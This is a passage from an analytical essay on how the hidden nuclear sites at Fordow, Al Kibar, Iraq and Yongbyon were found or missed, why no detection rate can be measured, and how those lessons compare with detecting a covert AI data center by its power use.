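In *Qom, In The Basement* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Joshua Pollack suspected that Iran had dropped the modified rule in 2007 to give itself a defense in case someone found a plant like this. He added that the main effect was to make outside analysts look harder for one.

### Why did Iran write the letter?

American officials said Iran wrote to the IAEA because it had learned that its secret was out. Within days, the journalist Gareth Porter disputed this in *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn’t Add Up* (Porter, 2009). He pointed out that an official first said the United States had "learned" that Iran knew, but later in the same briefing said only "we believe". He argued that Iran had always meant to declare the plant and timed the letter to strengthen its position before the October talks. He also doubted that American analysts knew what the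 site was, since Washington had told the IAEA nothing until three days after Iran's letter. A former official who had seen a summary of the intelligence told him, "I think they didn't have the goods on them."

Porter presented better evidence in a later article on ZNetwork. ElBaradei wrote in his 2011 memoir that he asked the State Department's Robert Einhorn why nobody had told him sooner, and that Einhorn replied that the United States "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Porter also noticed that in the government's Q&A, the answer to why Iran had come forward was "We do not know". The intelligence agencies drafted that part of the Q&A.

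So Porter was right that the official story about Iran's motive was an inference presented as a fact. His doubts about the intelligence are weaker. The Americans publicly gave the figure of about 3,000 centrifuges on September 25. Iran did not submit design information until October 18, and inspectors first entered the plant on October 26. They found it laid out for 16 groups of centrifuges, known as cascades, with approximately 3,000 machines in total. No centrifuges had been installed yet, but pipes, mounting pads and electrical cabinets had. The IAEA added that the extensive design information it had received from member states was consistent with what its inspectors saw. The three services are unlikely to have learned these details by studying tunnel entrances.

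The claim that Iran never meant to keep the plant secret is also hard to accept. Porter argued that Iran must have known satellites were watching the mountain. But Iran could have known that and still expected the watchers to see an ordinary military tunnel, as they reportedly did for some years. According to the State Department cable, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organization knew about the plant. That is an American claim, but such secrecy would be odd for a project that Iran planned to declare.

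Both explanations for the letter's timing could be true. Iran may have wanted to confess first because it suspected a leak and had important talks in ten days. Greg Thielmann, then on the staff of the Senate intelligence committee, told Porter that the letter looked hurriedly put together, but he called the evidence for the leak theory "all circumstantial".

Porter's criticism also applies to what officials said about bombs. At the briefing, an official called 3,000 centrifuges "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. The Q&A was more cautious and left open the possibility that Iran would use the plant for centrifuge research. Outside experts disagreed as well. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) lists a Federation of American Scientists calculation that Fordow was too small to be useful for either power reactors or weapons, and a reply from ISIS that it could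 make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the federation had estimated.

### When did construction begin?

The dates given in 2009 look contradictory, partly because they refer to different things.

| Who gave the date | Date | What began |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | The enrichment plant, in a shelter already built for emergencies |
| United States | Before March 2007 | The facility |
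| IAEA | 2002 to 2004, then from 2006 | Construction of some kind at the site |
| Brannan of ISIS | Between June 10, 2006 and June 17, 2007 | Conversion of the tunnels into an enrichment plant |

Iran said that its military had prepared "contingency centers" because of the threat of attack, and had given this one to the atomic energy organization as a backup for Natanz. Iran cited the cascades as evidence, since each would hold about 190 centrifuges rather than the 164 used at Natanz. A diplomat told Crail that Iranian officials had explained the different number as a way to fit the machines into an existing space, and had suggested that a tunnel designed for enrichment would have fit the usual arrangement.

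Brannan thought Iran's date was wrong, because the June 2007 picture shows construction already under way two weeks before the second half of the year began. He judged that work had started at least several weeks earlier, and possibly months. But his pictures cannot confirm the American date of March 2007, which falls in the year-long gap between his two images, so the builders could have started before or after that month. The IAEA also told Iran that member states put the start of design work in 2006, which satellite images cannot check.

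### The archive and the Al Ghadir project

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear documents. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, a 2019 ISIS report by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, uses them to argue that Fordow was an enrichment project from the start. It identifies the site as Al Ghadir, part of the Amad Plan, an early-2000s program to build five nuclear weapons, and dates the start of construction to as early as 2002.

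By their reading, Al Ghadir would take uranium already enriched to about 3 percent and raise it above 90 percent, enough for at least one or two weapons a year. The archive includes a draft order transferring that work from the atomic energy organization to the defense ministry. It also has a photograph of the support buildings, which they date to 2004 or earlier, and tunnel diagrams that match the entrances in satellite images.

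The early pictures did not settle what the digging was for. In 2009 ISIS thought the entrances visible in 2004 were probably not yet connected to enrichment. If the archive is authentic and the analysts have read it correctly, the builders were already digging for a centrifuge plant by 2004, and Iran's claim that it converted an emergency shelter is false.

Albright and colleagues also report that inspectors on their first visit saw workers in one of the two halls stripping out pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. The IAEA left this out of its 2009 account. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hastily converting a plant designed for highly enriched uranium into one for reactor fuel. Containers of highly enriched uranium must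 be small to avoid an accidental chain reaction, whereas a plant making reactor fuel needs room for much larger ones.

However, Israel chose to seize and share these files and has a strong interest in showing that Iran lied. The order is only a draft. The match between the diagrams and the tunnels is useful but not conclusive, since by 2018 anyone could look up satellite images of Fordow. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the inspectors' interpretation and that some evidence contradicts it. They also found nothing in the archive about what happened to the plant after Iran scaled back the Amad Plan in 2003, and Iran still denies that it ever designed Fordow for anything but low-enriched uranium. The case that enrichment was the plant's original purpose seems fairly strong, but Iran's intentions for it in 2009 are less certain.

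The archive played no part in finding Fordow, because Israel obtained it more than eight years after the disclosure. As far as Albright and colleagues can tell, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew about Al Ghadir until Israel had the archive. Intelligence services correctly counted the centrifuges in 2009 but had apparently missed the project's first years.

### Three years of watching

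Roughly three years passed between the CIA's first suspicion in 2006 and confident identification in 2009. If officials were already studying the site in 2004, identification took about five years. If Iran began building in 2002, it had been working on the site, with interruptions, for about seven years before anyone disclosed the plant.

The delay did not let Iran enrich uranium in secret at Fordow, because construction was slow too. NTI dates the start of operations to December 2011, more than two years after the disclosure, and by then inspectors were visiting regularly. But the delay did give Iran time to nearly finish the plant by 2009. One reporter asked the White House officials why they had not spoken up years earlier, when there was less to get rid of. Iran kept the plant, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

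Identifying Fordow took three years, which was fast enough because the plant took longer than that to build. An equally long search would be too late for a data center that could be built in two years, because the data center could already have been running for a year.

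## How was the building at Al Kibar identified as a reactor?

American analysts identified the building at Al Kibar as a nuclear reactor in the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside it. Syria had begun building it near the Euphrates in 2001. The analysts had picked it out of satellite images in 2005 or 2006 but could not tell what it was for. By the time they identified it, the reactor was months from completion. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

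Most of the public evidence comes from two American accounts. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the transcript of a briefing on April 24, 2008, at which unnamed officials showed reporters slides and a video. Jeffrey Lewis's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), published on Arms Control Wonk that September, reprints a timeline by the CIA's director, Michael Hayden. In both, officials were describing their own success, and Lewis wrote that he was "inherently suspicious of such accounts".

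### Suspicious people, but no place

From 2001 onward, American agencies collected information showing that North Korean nuclear organizations were dealing with senior Syrian officials. Analysts then reread older reports and concluded that the contacts had probably begun around 1997. By 2003 they judged the dealings were probably nuclear, because of who was taking part. Senior staff from Yongbyon, where North Korea has its plutonium reactor, had visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. But nobody could say what the project was or where it was.

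In 2005 the agencies received indications that the project was in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large, unidentified building in a canyon near the river. Unlike at Fordow, analysts started with people they suspected and then had to find the site.

*The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) cites an earlier clue reported by Der Spiegel. In the spring of 2004, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, reportedly noticed an unusual number of calls between North Korea and Al Kibar. If so, the Americans knew the name of the place a year before the officials claimed to know even the region. The officials may have left this out to protect the interception, or Der Spiegel's sources may have made the clue sound more precise than it was.

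The CIA's public reports to Congress are also hard to reconcile with a steadily growing suspicion. Crail points out in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the reports for 2001 to 2006 did not name North Korea as a possible source of Syria's nuclear technology. In the 2004 report, the CIA instead expressed concern about the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan. The CIA may have kept its best information out of the unclassified reports, but the pattern may also have looked much clearer in 2008 than it had at the time.

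Israel also knew little. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Dover and Goodman, cites a report that Israel found the reactor when it reviewed its intelligence after failing to notice Libya's nuclear program. According to Oleson, Mossad analysts reported in February 2004 that Syria had a program too, but the agency's head, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. Amos Yadlin, who led Israeli military intelligence when the reactor was discovered, put Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100" in an interview, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

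### Curtain walls and a false roof

*The Attack on Syria's al-Kibar Nuclear Facility* (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009) reports that the IAEA later used satellite images to date the start of construction to between April 26 and August 4, 2001. But when American analysts first noticed the building, its exterior was already complete, and the only high-quality earlier images in their archive showed much the same thing. As at Natanz, the building would have been easiest to identify from above before the roof was on.

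The bare reactor hall at Al Kibar had an outline very like that of the reactor building at Yongbyon. Once the hall was finished, the builders surrounded it with thin curtain walls and put a light false roof on top, so that it looked like a plain box. The canyon hid the building from a distance, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

An official said that an analyst would normally expect to see a massive electrical supply, massive ventilation and, above all, a cooling system at a reactor. None of these was visible from outside. Oleson adds that the building lacked the dome that many people associate with reactors.

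The site apparently had little visible protection either. Oleson, drawing on Yaakov Katz's book *Shadow Strike*, describes no visible guards or nearby anti-aircraft missiles, animals wandering among the rubble, and a reactor that looked like an old Ottoman fort. Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman claim that Russian-built Tor-M1 air defenses protected the site, though they may be referring to Syria's defenses more generally. If Oleson is right, Syria accepted a greater risk of being bombed to reduce the risk of discovery. Iran made the opposite choice at Fordow, where anti-aircraft missiles attracted the CIA's attention.

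### Matching the photographs

In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras. They showed the inside and outside of a building at several stages of construction, including before the curtain walls went up.

Analysts checked that the photographs showed Al Kibar and not some other building, such as the one at Yongbyon, by comparing the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in overhead images of the site. One official described tracing the details outward from a crawlspace to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct. The overhead image showed the same duct coming out of the same window.

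They also had to show that the equipment was a reactor. The suspected type uses graphite to slow neutrons, so it can run on natural uranium and doesn't require an enrichment plant. Carbon dioxide carries heat away from the fuel. Control rods and fuel go in through vertical tubes, which leave a grid of holes in the top of the reactor.

One photograph showed these tubes before the builders poured concrete around them. Their arrangement was similar to the one at Yongbyon. Another photograph showed a steel liner covered in small pipes, which would carry water to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. A later picture showed the liner in place inside its concrete vessel, a structure with no obvious use except as a reactor.

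Analysts used the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the building, with heavily shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a probable pool for spent fuel. After the Israeli raid, Syria blew up the rest of the building on October 10, 2007, and unintentionally exposed the thick concrete structures inside. Their layout matched the model. This is good evidence that the photographs were genuine, because whoever supplied them had no control over what the demolition would expose. In a cruder check, Albright and Brannan of ISIS found that the building's footprint was about the same size as Yongbyon's.

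The resemblance is weaker evidence that North Koreans helped to build it. The officials stressed that only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years. But a reporter at the briefing pointed out that the design came from Calder Hall, an early British plant, and had long been available. Lewis made a similar objection and wondered whether Syria could have done more on its own than the Americans assumed.

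The officials had other evidence of North Korean involvement, including a suspected cargo shipment in 2006. They also showed a photograph of Chon Chibu, who ran Yongbyon's fuel plant, standing with Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. A car behind them had Syrian license plates. The picture was undated and did not show the reactor, so it was better evidence of nuclear contacts between the two countries than of North Korean help at Al Kibar.

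### Cooling pipes, but no power lines

A reactor gives off so much heat that its cooling system is hard to hide forever. The Yongbyon reactor produces 25 megawatts of heat, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, and the officials thought the Syrian reactor was of similar size. About 19,000 H100s would give off the same amount of heat, at 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

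Syria planned to cool the reactor with water from the Euphrates. Pipes ran up the canyon from the river to an underground tank. Pumps would send the water from there through the heat exchangers, and a separate pipeline would return the heated water to the river. Hayden dated the pipe-laying to the spring of 2007. The pipeline and pump house looked complete from the outside in early August. No work that satellites could see remained after that, so the Americans had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time, although testing would probably take weeks or months.

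Analysts never saw power lines or heavy electrical equipment at the building. Before the photographs arrived, this made it look less like a reactor. Once analysts knew that it was one, the missing equipment became evidence about its purpose, because a reactor with no power lines or switching equipment could not supply electricity to anyone.

Hayden acknowledged a report from "a foreign partner" first identified the building as a reactor. But he claimed his analysts would soon have worked it out anyway. They already considered the building suspicious and knew about the North Korean contacts, so in his view the cooling pipes would have left "little doubt".

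Hayden may have been too confident. Analysts also considered whether the building was a conventional power plant or a water treatment works, both of which might need pipes to a river. They rejected a power plant because they saw no turbines or fuel storage for an oil-fired plant, and a treatment works because no pipes carried treated water away. That reasoning might have produced a strong suspicion without the photographs. However, Oleson lists the riverside cooling station among the evidence that still left many unknowns before the photographs arrived. Hayden's claim also can't be tested, because the pipes and the photographs appeared in the same spring.

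The building could be seen in the right satellite images from 2001 onward, but as far as the public record shows, nobody knew it was a reactor until they had evidence from inside.

### Vienna or London?

The American officials would not say where the photographs came from. One told reporters only that "we acquired the photos".

The best-known account is David Makovsky's 2012 New Yorker article. According to Ynetnews' *IAF dropped 17 tons of explosives on Syria reactor in '07*, which summarizes the article, Mossad agents raided Othman's home in Vienna in March 2007 and obtained about three dozen color photographs. Al Majalla, also following Makovsky, says that Othman was at an IAEA board meeting at the time and that the agents took less than an hour. Oleson, citing Katz, adds that they copied his hard drive and installed software to keep monitoring the computer.

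Other accounts place the theft in London. Der Spiegel, according to Oleson, said it happened during a visit by Othman. Bar-Zohar and Mishal's history of the Mossad, which also credits the agency with finding Natanz, gives a different version, which Al Majalla retells. In that version, a senior Syrian official left his laptop in a London hotel room in July 2007 while he went to a meeting. Two agents entered, installed software and copied plans, letters and photographs. Al Majalla suggests that the official may have been General Mohammed Suleiman, President Bashar al-Assad's adviser on strategic weapons.

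A third account does not involve a computer. Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman cite an ABC News report that the Mossad learned of the site in the summer of 2007 and obtained photographs and video from either a mole it had placed inside or a worker it had recruited there.

The dates fit the Vienna account better. Dagan took the material to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on March 8, and Israel told the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, on April 18. Hayden said that a group of his officers began working overtime on the reactor in April. A theft in July could not have produced photographs that the Americans already had in the spring, and the ABC version has the same problem. The hotel operation could have been a second theft that confirmed the first. It could also be a garbled version of the Vienna story, since the London laptop supposedly also contained a picture of Othman with a North Korean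 nuclear official.

A picture of Othman would naturally be on his computer, which fits the Vienna account. That account has less support than it seems to, because Ynetnews, Oleson and Al Majalla all rely on Makovsky. Katz's book gives it some more support. Yadlin said in August 2026 that Israel had obtained the images through "an operation with a Syrian scientist". Othman is a physicist, so this could mean the theft from his computer, but it could also mean that a scientist cooperated.

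### A reactor, but was it for weapons?

The American government had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons four years earlier. According to Oleson, President Bush told his intelligence chiefs that the work on Al Kibar had "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". The chiefs set up a team to challenge the conclusion that the building was a reactor, and the team reported that if it was not a nuclear reactor, it was a fake one. Analysts also concluded that North Korea was building the reactor for Syria, and doing so for cash, after testing whether North Korea might want it for itself to replace the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down.

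The officials gave a separate level of confidence for each of their four conclusions:

- The building was a nuclear reactor: high confidence.
- North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade: high confidence.
- North Koreans were helping to build this reactor: medium confidence at the time of the strike, and higher afterward.
- The reactor was for a weapons program: low confidence.

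One official explained that "low confidence" meant they believed the claim but had much less physical evidence for it. They had found no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar, although a plutonium program needs one, and they could not say where Syria would get its uranium. When a reporter said the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, an official agreed.

Their case for a weapons program therefore rested on ruling out other uses. The reactor could not supply electricity, it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had, and Syria would hardly have taken on such expense and political risk for no reason. This argument is reasonable, but it is an inference about intentions. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was less careful, claiming "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

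Israel was willing to act on this evidence, but according to Ynetnews, the Bush administration did not think it was enough to justify a preemptive strike. Israeli military intelligence believed it had about two months before the reactor started, according to Al Majalla. Crail points out that without a known source of fuel, nobody could say when the reactor would be fully running. Albright and Brannan later called Israel's view a worst-case assessment.

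After the strike, the United States kept silent for more than seven months. A senior official said the government had feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. By April 2008 it thought this risk had fallen, and it hoped that disclosure would help in its nuclear talks with North Korea.

### A bulldozed site

In the meantime, outsiders had only leaks and satellite images of a box-shaped building to go on. In October 2007 ISIS published images of the site and cautiously supported the idea that it had been a reactor. Joseph Cirincione, a nonproliferation expert, and Mohamed ElBaradei, still head of the IAEA, were skeptical, according to NTI. The IAEA also examined satellite images that autumn, without reaching a conclusion. Such doubts were reasonable given the limited evidence.

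The United States gave the IAEA its information on the day of the briefing. ElBaradei promised to investigate whether it was true, and criticized the decision to withhold it until then and Israel's decision to bomb first. Syria insisted that the building was a military site and compared the American claims to those about Iraq.

IAEA inspectors visited once, on June 23, 2008. By then Syria had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. That November the agency reported that the old building had been large enough for the alleged reactor and that its containment structure resembled the shielding a reactor needs. The site also had suitable pumping equipment, and the inspectors' samples contained a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium.

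Syria said the uranium came from Israeli munitions. The IAEA replied in February 2009 that the particles' characteristics made this unlikely. It also rejected the argument that a military site was exempt from inspection. Syria stopped answering the agency's letters that August. On May 24, 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred it to the UN Security Council, but the investigation then stalled. The Islamic State group took over the site in 2015 and held the area until 2017.

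### Fuel behind the walls

In 2024, shortly before Assad fell, the IAEA took samples at three places with suspected links to Al Kibar. At one, it found more particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). In June 2025, Syria's new government agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access.

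The largest discovery came from Syria's government, which told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material in a letter of July 17, 2026, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it. The inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. About 55 tons of it was in fuel rods, Al-Monitor (2026) reports.

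Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. On September 1 the IAEA dropped the words "very likely" and told its members that Syria had been building a reactor there. It also found that Syria had failed to report the store and a plant that made the reactor's fuel. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

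The fuel fills one of the two large gaps in the American case from 2008, but the other, reprocessing, is only partly filled. Al Majalla reports that the IAEA linked one site to planned reprocessing, but it does not report that Syria ever ran a reprocessing plant or separated plutonium. Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for making weapons material, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The claim that the reactor was for weapons is therefore stronger than in 2008, but it is still an inference.

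On September 9 the board voted unanimously to end its investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear*. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reports that the resolution credited the new authorities with helping to resolve all outstanding questions. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026), the British delegate, supported the resolution but said there was "a wider story to be told", including where the uranium came from. ISIS said the full scope of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's help was still unknown.

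Years before the fuel was discovered, there were allegations that Syria had about 50 metric tons of natural uranium, close to the amount later found in the rods. But inspectors did not reach the fuel until almost nineteen years after the raid, when a new government told them where to look.

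## How often were secret nuclear sites missed or found late?

The frequency is unknown because sites that were never found are missing from the record. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were all found, so studying only those three may make detection seem more reliable than it is. Outsiders did worse with two other enrichment programs. Iraq spent most of the 1980s working on an enrichment method that outsiders largely failed to recognize until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea built a centrifuge hall at its best-known nuclear site, and the public learned of it only after the North Koreans showed it to a visiting American in 2010.

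### Iraq revives an old method

Iraq began working on electromagnetic enrichment in the early 1980s. This method uses machines called calutrons, which turn uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bend the beam with a magnet. The lighter atoms curve more tightly than the heavier ones and land in a separate collector. American engineers used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but gave them up soon afterward because they were slow and used huge amounts of electricity.

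Throughout this period, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research center, and checked the material that Iraq had reported. They had no routine way to look for plants elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that safeguards largely missed the Iraqi program, and that this failure exposed undeclared sites and foreign procurement as loopholes.

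Intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear program, although they could look wherever they liked. Few analysts expected a government to revive a technique that the United States had dropped in the 1940s. Planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, according to an official American survey of the air war, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

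Iraq was also developing centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, say the effort began in the summer of 1987. They say several disaffected German engineers helped Iraq build a modified version of an old European design, which it tested just before the war.

Inspectors found the calutrons because Iraq lost the Gulf War and the ceasefire terms let them visit suspected sites as well as declared ones. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the program, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed the equipment on trucks as Iraqi personnel drove it away from a military site. Iraq admitted to the program the next month. If it had not invaded Kuwait, it might have kept the program secret for years longer.

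Calutrons use a great deal of power, but this did not reveal Iraq's program to analysts who were looking for something else. A data center's electricity use may not reveal it either.

### The hall at Yongbyon

In November 2010 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. In a building in the fuel-fabrication area, his hosts showed him what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. They told him work on the plant had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors.

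Hecker describes a hurried tour by guides who clearly had instructions to show only the basics and answer as few questions as possible. On the same trip he saw the pit for a new reactor, roughly 40 by 50 meters and 7 meters deep, which analysts had already identified from overhead images. But the centrifuges were indoors, in a part of the complex where outsiders expected to find a fuel factory.

Outsiders suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium somewhere. Reports in 2002 said the country had been in contact with the trafficker A. Q. Khan and was developing a centrifuge. But Wood and colleagues wrote that as of July 2008 no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged, although traces of highly enriched uranium were reported on North Korean documents. The suspicion was public for about eight years before anyone could publicly identify a plant.

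Part of the delay may have been political. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski says the United States acted "only very belatedly" on intelligence about North Korean enrichment. If he is right, better satellites or more informants would not have eliminated the whole delay.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2018), most analysts think North Korea has at least one centrifuge plant besides the one at Yongbyon, and many think it has at least as much enrichment capacity outside Yongbyon as inside it. The leading candidate is a site called Kangsong. North Korea has since released photographs of centrifuge halls, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* says there is no definitive proof of where they were taken, and Kangsong's purpose remains unverified. More than a decade after Hecker's visit, outsiders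 still could not list North Korea's enrichment plants with confidence.

### Baker's review of the record

Baker's review covers nonproliferation treaties, American and Soviet or Russian limits on deployed nuclear weapons, and nuclear test bans, and relies mainly on reports from NTI and the IAEA. He finds that safeguards designed for declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. But he says all of the associated weapons programs were "discovered or abandoned before they developed nuclear weapons".

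North Korea is the hardest case for that claim. Inspectors found in 1992 that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Outsiders therefore discovered the plutonium program before the first test, as Baker's wording requires, but the discovery did not stop North Korea from building weapons. Outsiders learned of the centrifuge hall after two nuclear tests. The hall falls outside Baker's count if one accepts that North Korea had left the treaty by then, because it no longer had to declare the hall to the IAEA. Baker notes that one state left the treaty and developed nuclear weapons.

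His finding is therefore about whether anyone, including armies and spies, noticed a violation in time. Iraq's program, for example, became known after the Gulf War.

Baker is more positive about the stronger system that followed, in which the Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access. He reports that this system has had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. This record is short, because by his account there were at most a few such attempts.

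Fordow might also be an exception. Iran had not ratified the Additional Protocol but applied it voluntarily for a time after late 2003. If Iran was already digging the tunnels to house centrifuges by then, as Albright and colleagues believe, inspectors missed the project despite the wider access the protocol gave them.

National intelligence agencies have also been poor at forecasting nuclear programs. Introducing a set of historical studies of India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and the Khan network, Bowen and colleagues conclude that the United States has more often been wrong than right in predicting when a country might develop a nuclear capability. Forecasting a date is a different task from finding a hidden site, but a government that expects no program for ten years is less likely to search for one now.

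### A plant that fits in a cafeteria

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that future secret programs may be harder to find than the known cases suggest. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. A state that did so would leave fewer purchases to trace. He also says that centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect.

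In an article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million.

According to *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, about 1,000 Pakistani-type P-2 centrifuges could produce 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, which is the IAEA's significant quantity. They would occupy about 500 square meters and draw about 200 kilowatts. The halls at Natanz had room for about fifty times as many centrifuges.

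Remote sensors can detect little from a plant like this. It can look like any other industrial building. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, comparable to an average food-service facility, and say that infrared imaging cannot detect it. Little uranium gas escapes, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure and air tends to leak in instead. Wood and colleagues say that nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away. A sensor with that range could help check a suspect building but is impractical for searching a whole country.

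That range is uncertain because it depends on how much gas a plant leaks. Kemp pointed out in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (2010) that nobody had published experimentally derived figures for routine leaks from centrifuge plants or from conversion plants, which make the uranium gas that centrifuges use. In an earlier paper, *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, he proposed looking instead for the conversion plants, which might be easier to detect than the centrifuges.

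He has also proposed scattering cheap air sensors around a country to look for a dust that forms when uranium gas meets moist air. But Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reported that no robust system of this kind had been deployed. He expected simple countermeasures to limit such systems and thought long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

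The three main cases broadly fit Kemp's argument, since satellites alone did not establish what any of the buildings was for. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp says that making bomb material takes many people and a long time, which gives traditional intelligence "some chance" of finding a program. This is slightly at odds with his cafeteria plant, which has only a few dozen technicians. One of them might still talk, but an intelligence agency would have far fewer people to recruit from than it did in Iran's program.

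### The same comparison for 10,000 chips

Kemp's argument depends on the plant being small and using little power, and a large AI data center is bigger and uses more power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 13 megawatts of IT power and fill 1,250 servers, or a little over 300 racks at four servers per rack. At 6 to 7 square meters per rack, including space for aisles, power supplies and cooling, they would take up roughly 2,000 square meters, though the actual figure could easily be half or double that.

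| | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year | Data center with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | About 500 square meters | About 2,000 square meters |
| Power | About 200 kilowatts | About 13,000 kilowatts |
| Power per square meter | About 400 watts | About 6,500 watts |

The data center needs about four times the floor space of the centrifuge plant but 65 times the power. The plant's 200 kilowatts would run only about 150 H100s. Even if a state split its chips among sites of 5,000, each site would draw more than 30 times as much power as the plant.

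The data center's power use per square meter is closer to that of an older gaseous diffusion plant. Most enrichment plants used this method before centrifuges became standard, pushing uranium gas through porous barriers with hundreds or thousands of large compressors. Wood and colleagues put the power use of these plants at about 10,000 watts per square meter and contrast them with centrifuge plants, which are much easier to hide.

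So Kemp's conclusion about remote sensing does not carry over directly to a data center of this size. By his reasoning, a data center would be as hard to find as a centrifuge plant only if the forbidden activity needed just a few hundred chips, or if chips became far more efficient. But noticing a site's power use would not be enough to identify it as a hidden data center, because factories and lawful data centers also use many megawatts.

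### Why there is no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of sites found divided by the number that existed. Historians can count the sites found, at least roughly, but not the total, which includes any sites that are still secret.

The share of secret plants that searchers have found can't be calculated from the public record, because the record doesn't include plants that are still hidden. Suppose searchers have found four. That is 100 percent if no others exist, 50 percent if another four are still hidden, and 25 percent if another twelve are. Finding a fifth plant wouldn't reveal the share either, since it could mean that searchers had improved or that more states were cheating.

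The plants that searchers find are also unlikely to be typical. Natanz was enormous, and Fordow had missiles beside it. If small, inconspicuous plants exist, they are the most likely to be missing from the count, so past success in finding large plants is weak evidence of how likely searchers are to find a small one.

The record may also undercount recent secret projects, because some take years to discover. Outsiders took most of a decade to recognize Iraq's calutrons. If a state began a similar project five years ago and it takes as long to find, it will not appear on any list today.

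When a government falls, loses a war or gives up its program, inspectors can partly check what analysts knew against what was there. In Iraq in 1991, analysts had missed most of the sites. In Syria, they had correctly suspected a reactor but had not found its fuel. American and British intelligence made the opposite error before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, describing a weapons program when searchers later found none. There are only a few such cases, and states that collapse or surrender may be better or worse at hiding things than other states.

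### Modeling the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog reason about future detection without a measured detection rate. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They worry that AI will speed up the technologies for secret building by replacing some of the expertise a weapons program needs, while governments improve detection only in occasional jumps after a crisis. They call their model a heuristic and say it is not meant to predict the future.

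Allison and Herzog's model gives each side a score. The hiding side starts at 20 and the searchers at 50. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the hiding side's score minus the searchers', so it starts at −30. The scores have no natural unit. Their starting values reflect Allison and Herzog's view that searchers currently have a clear lead.

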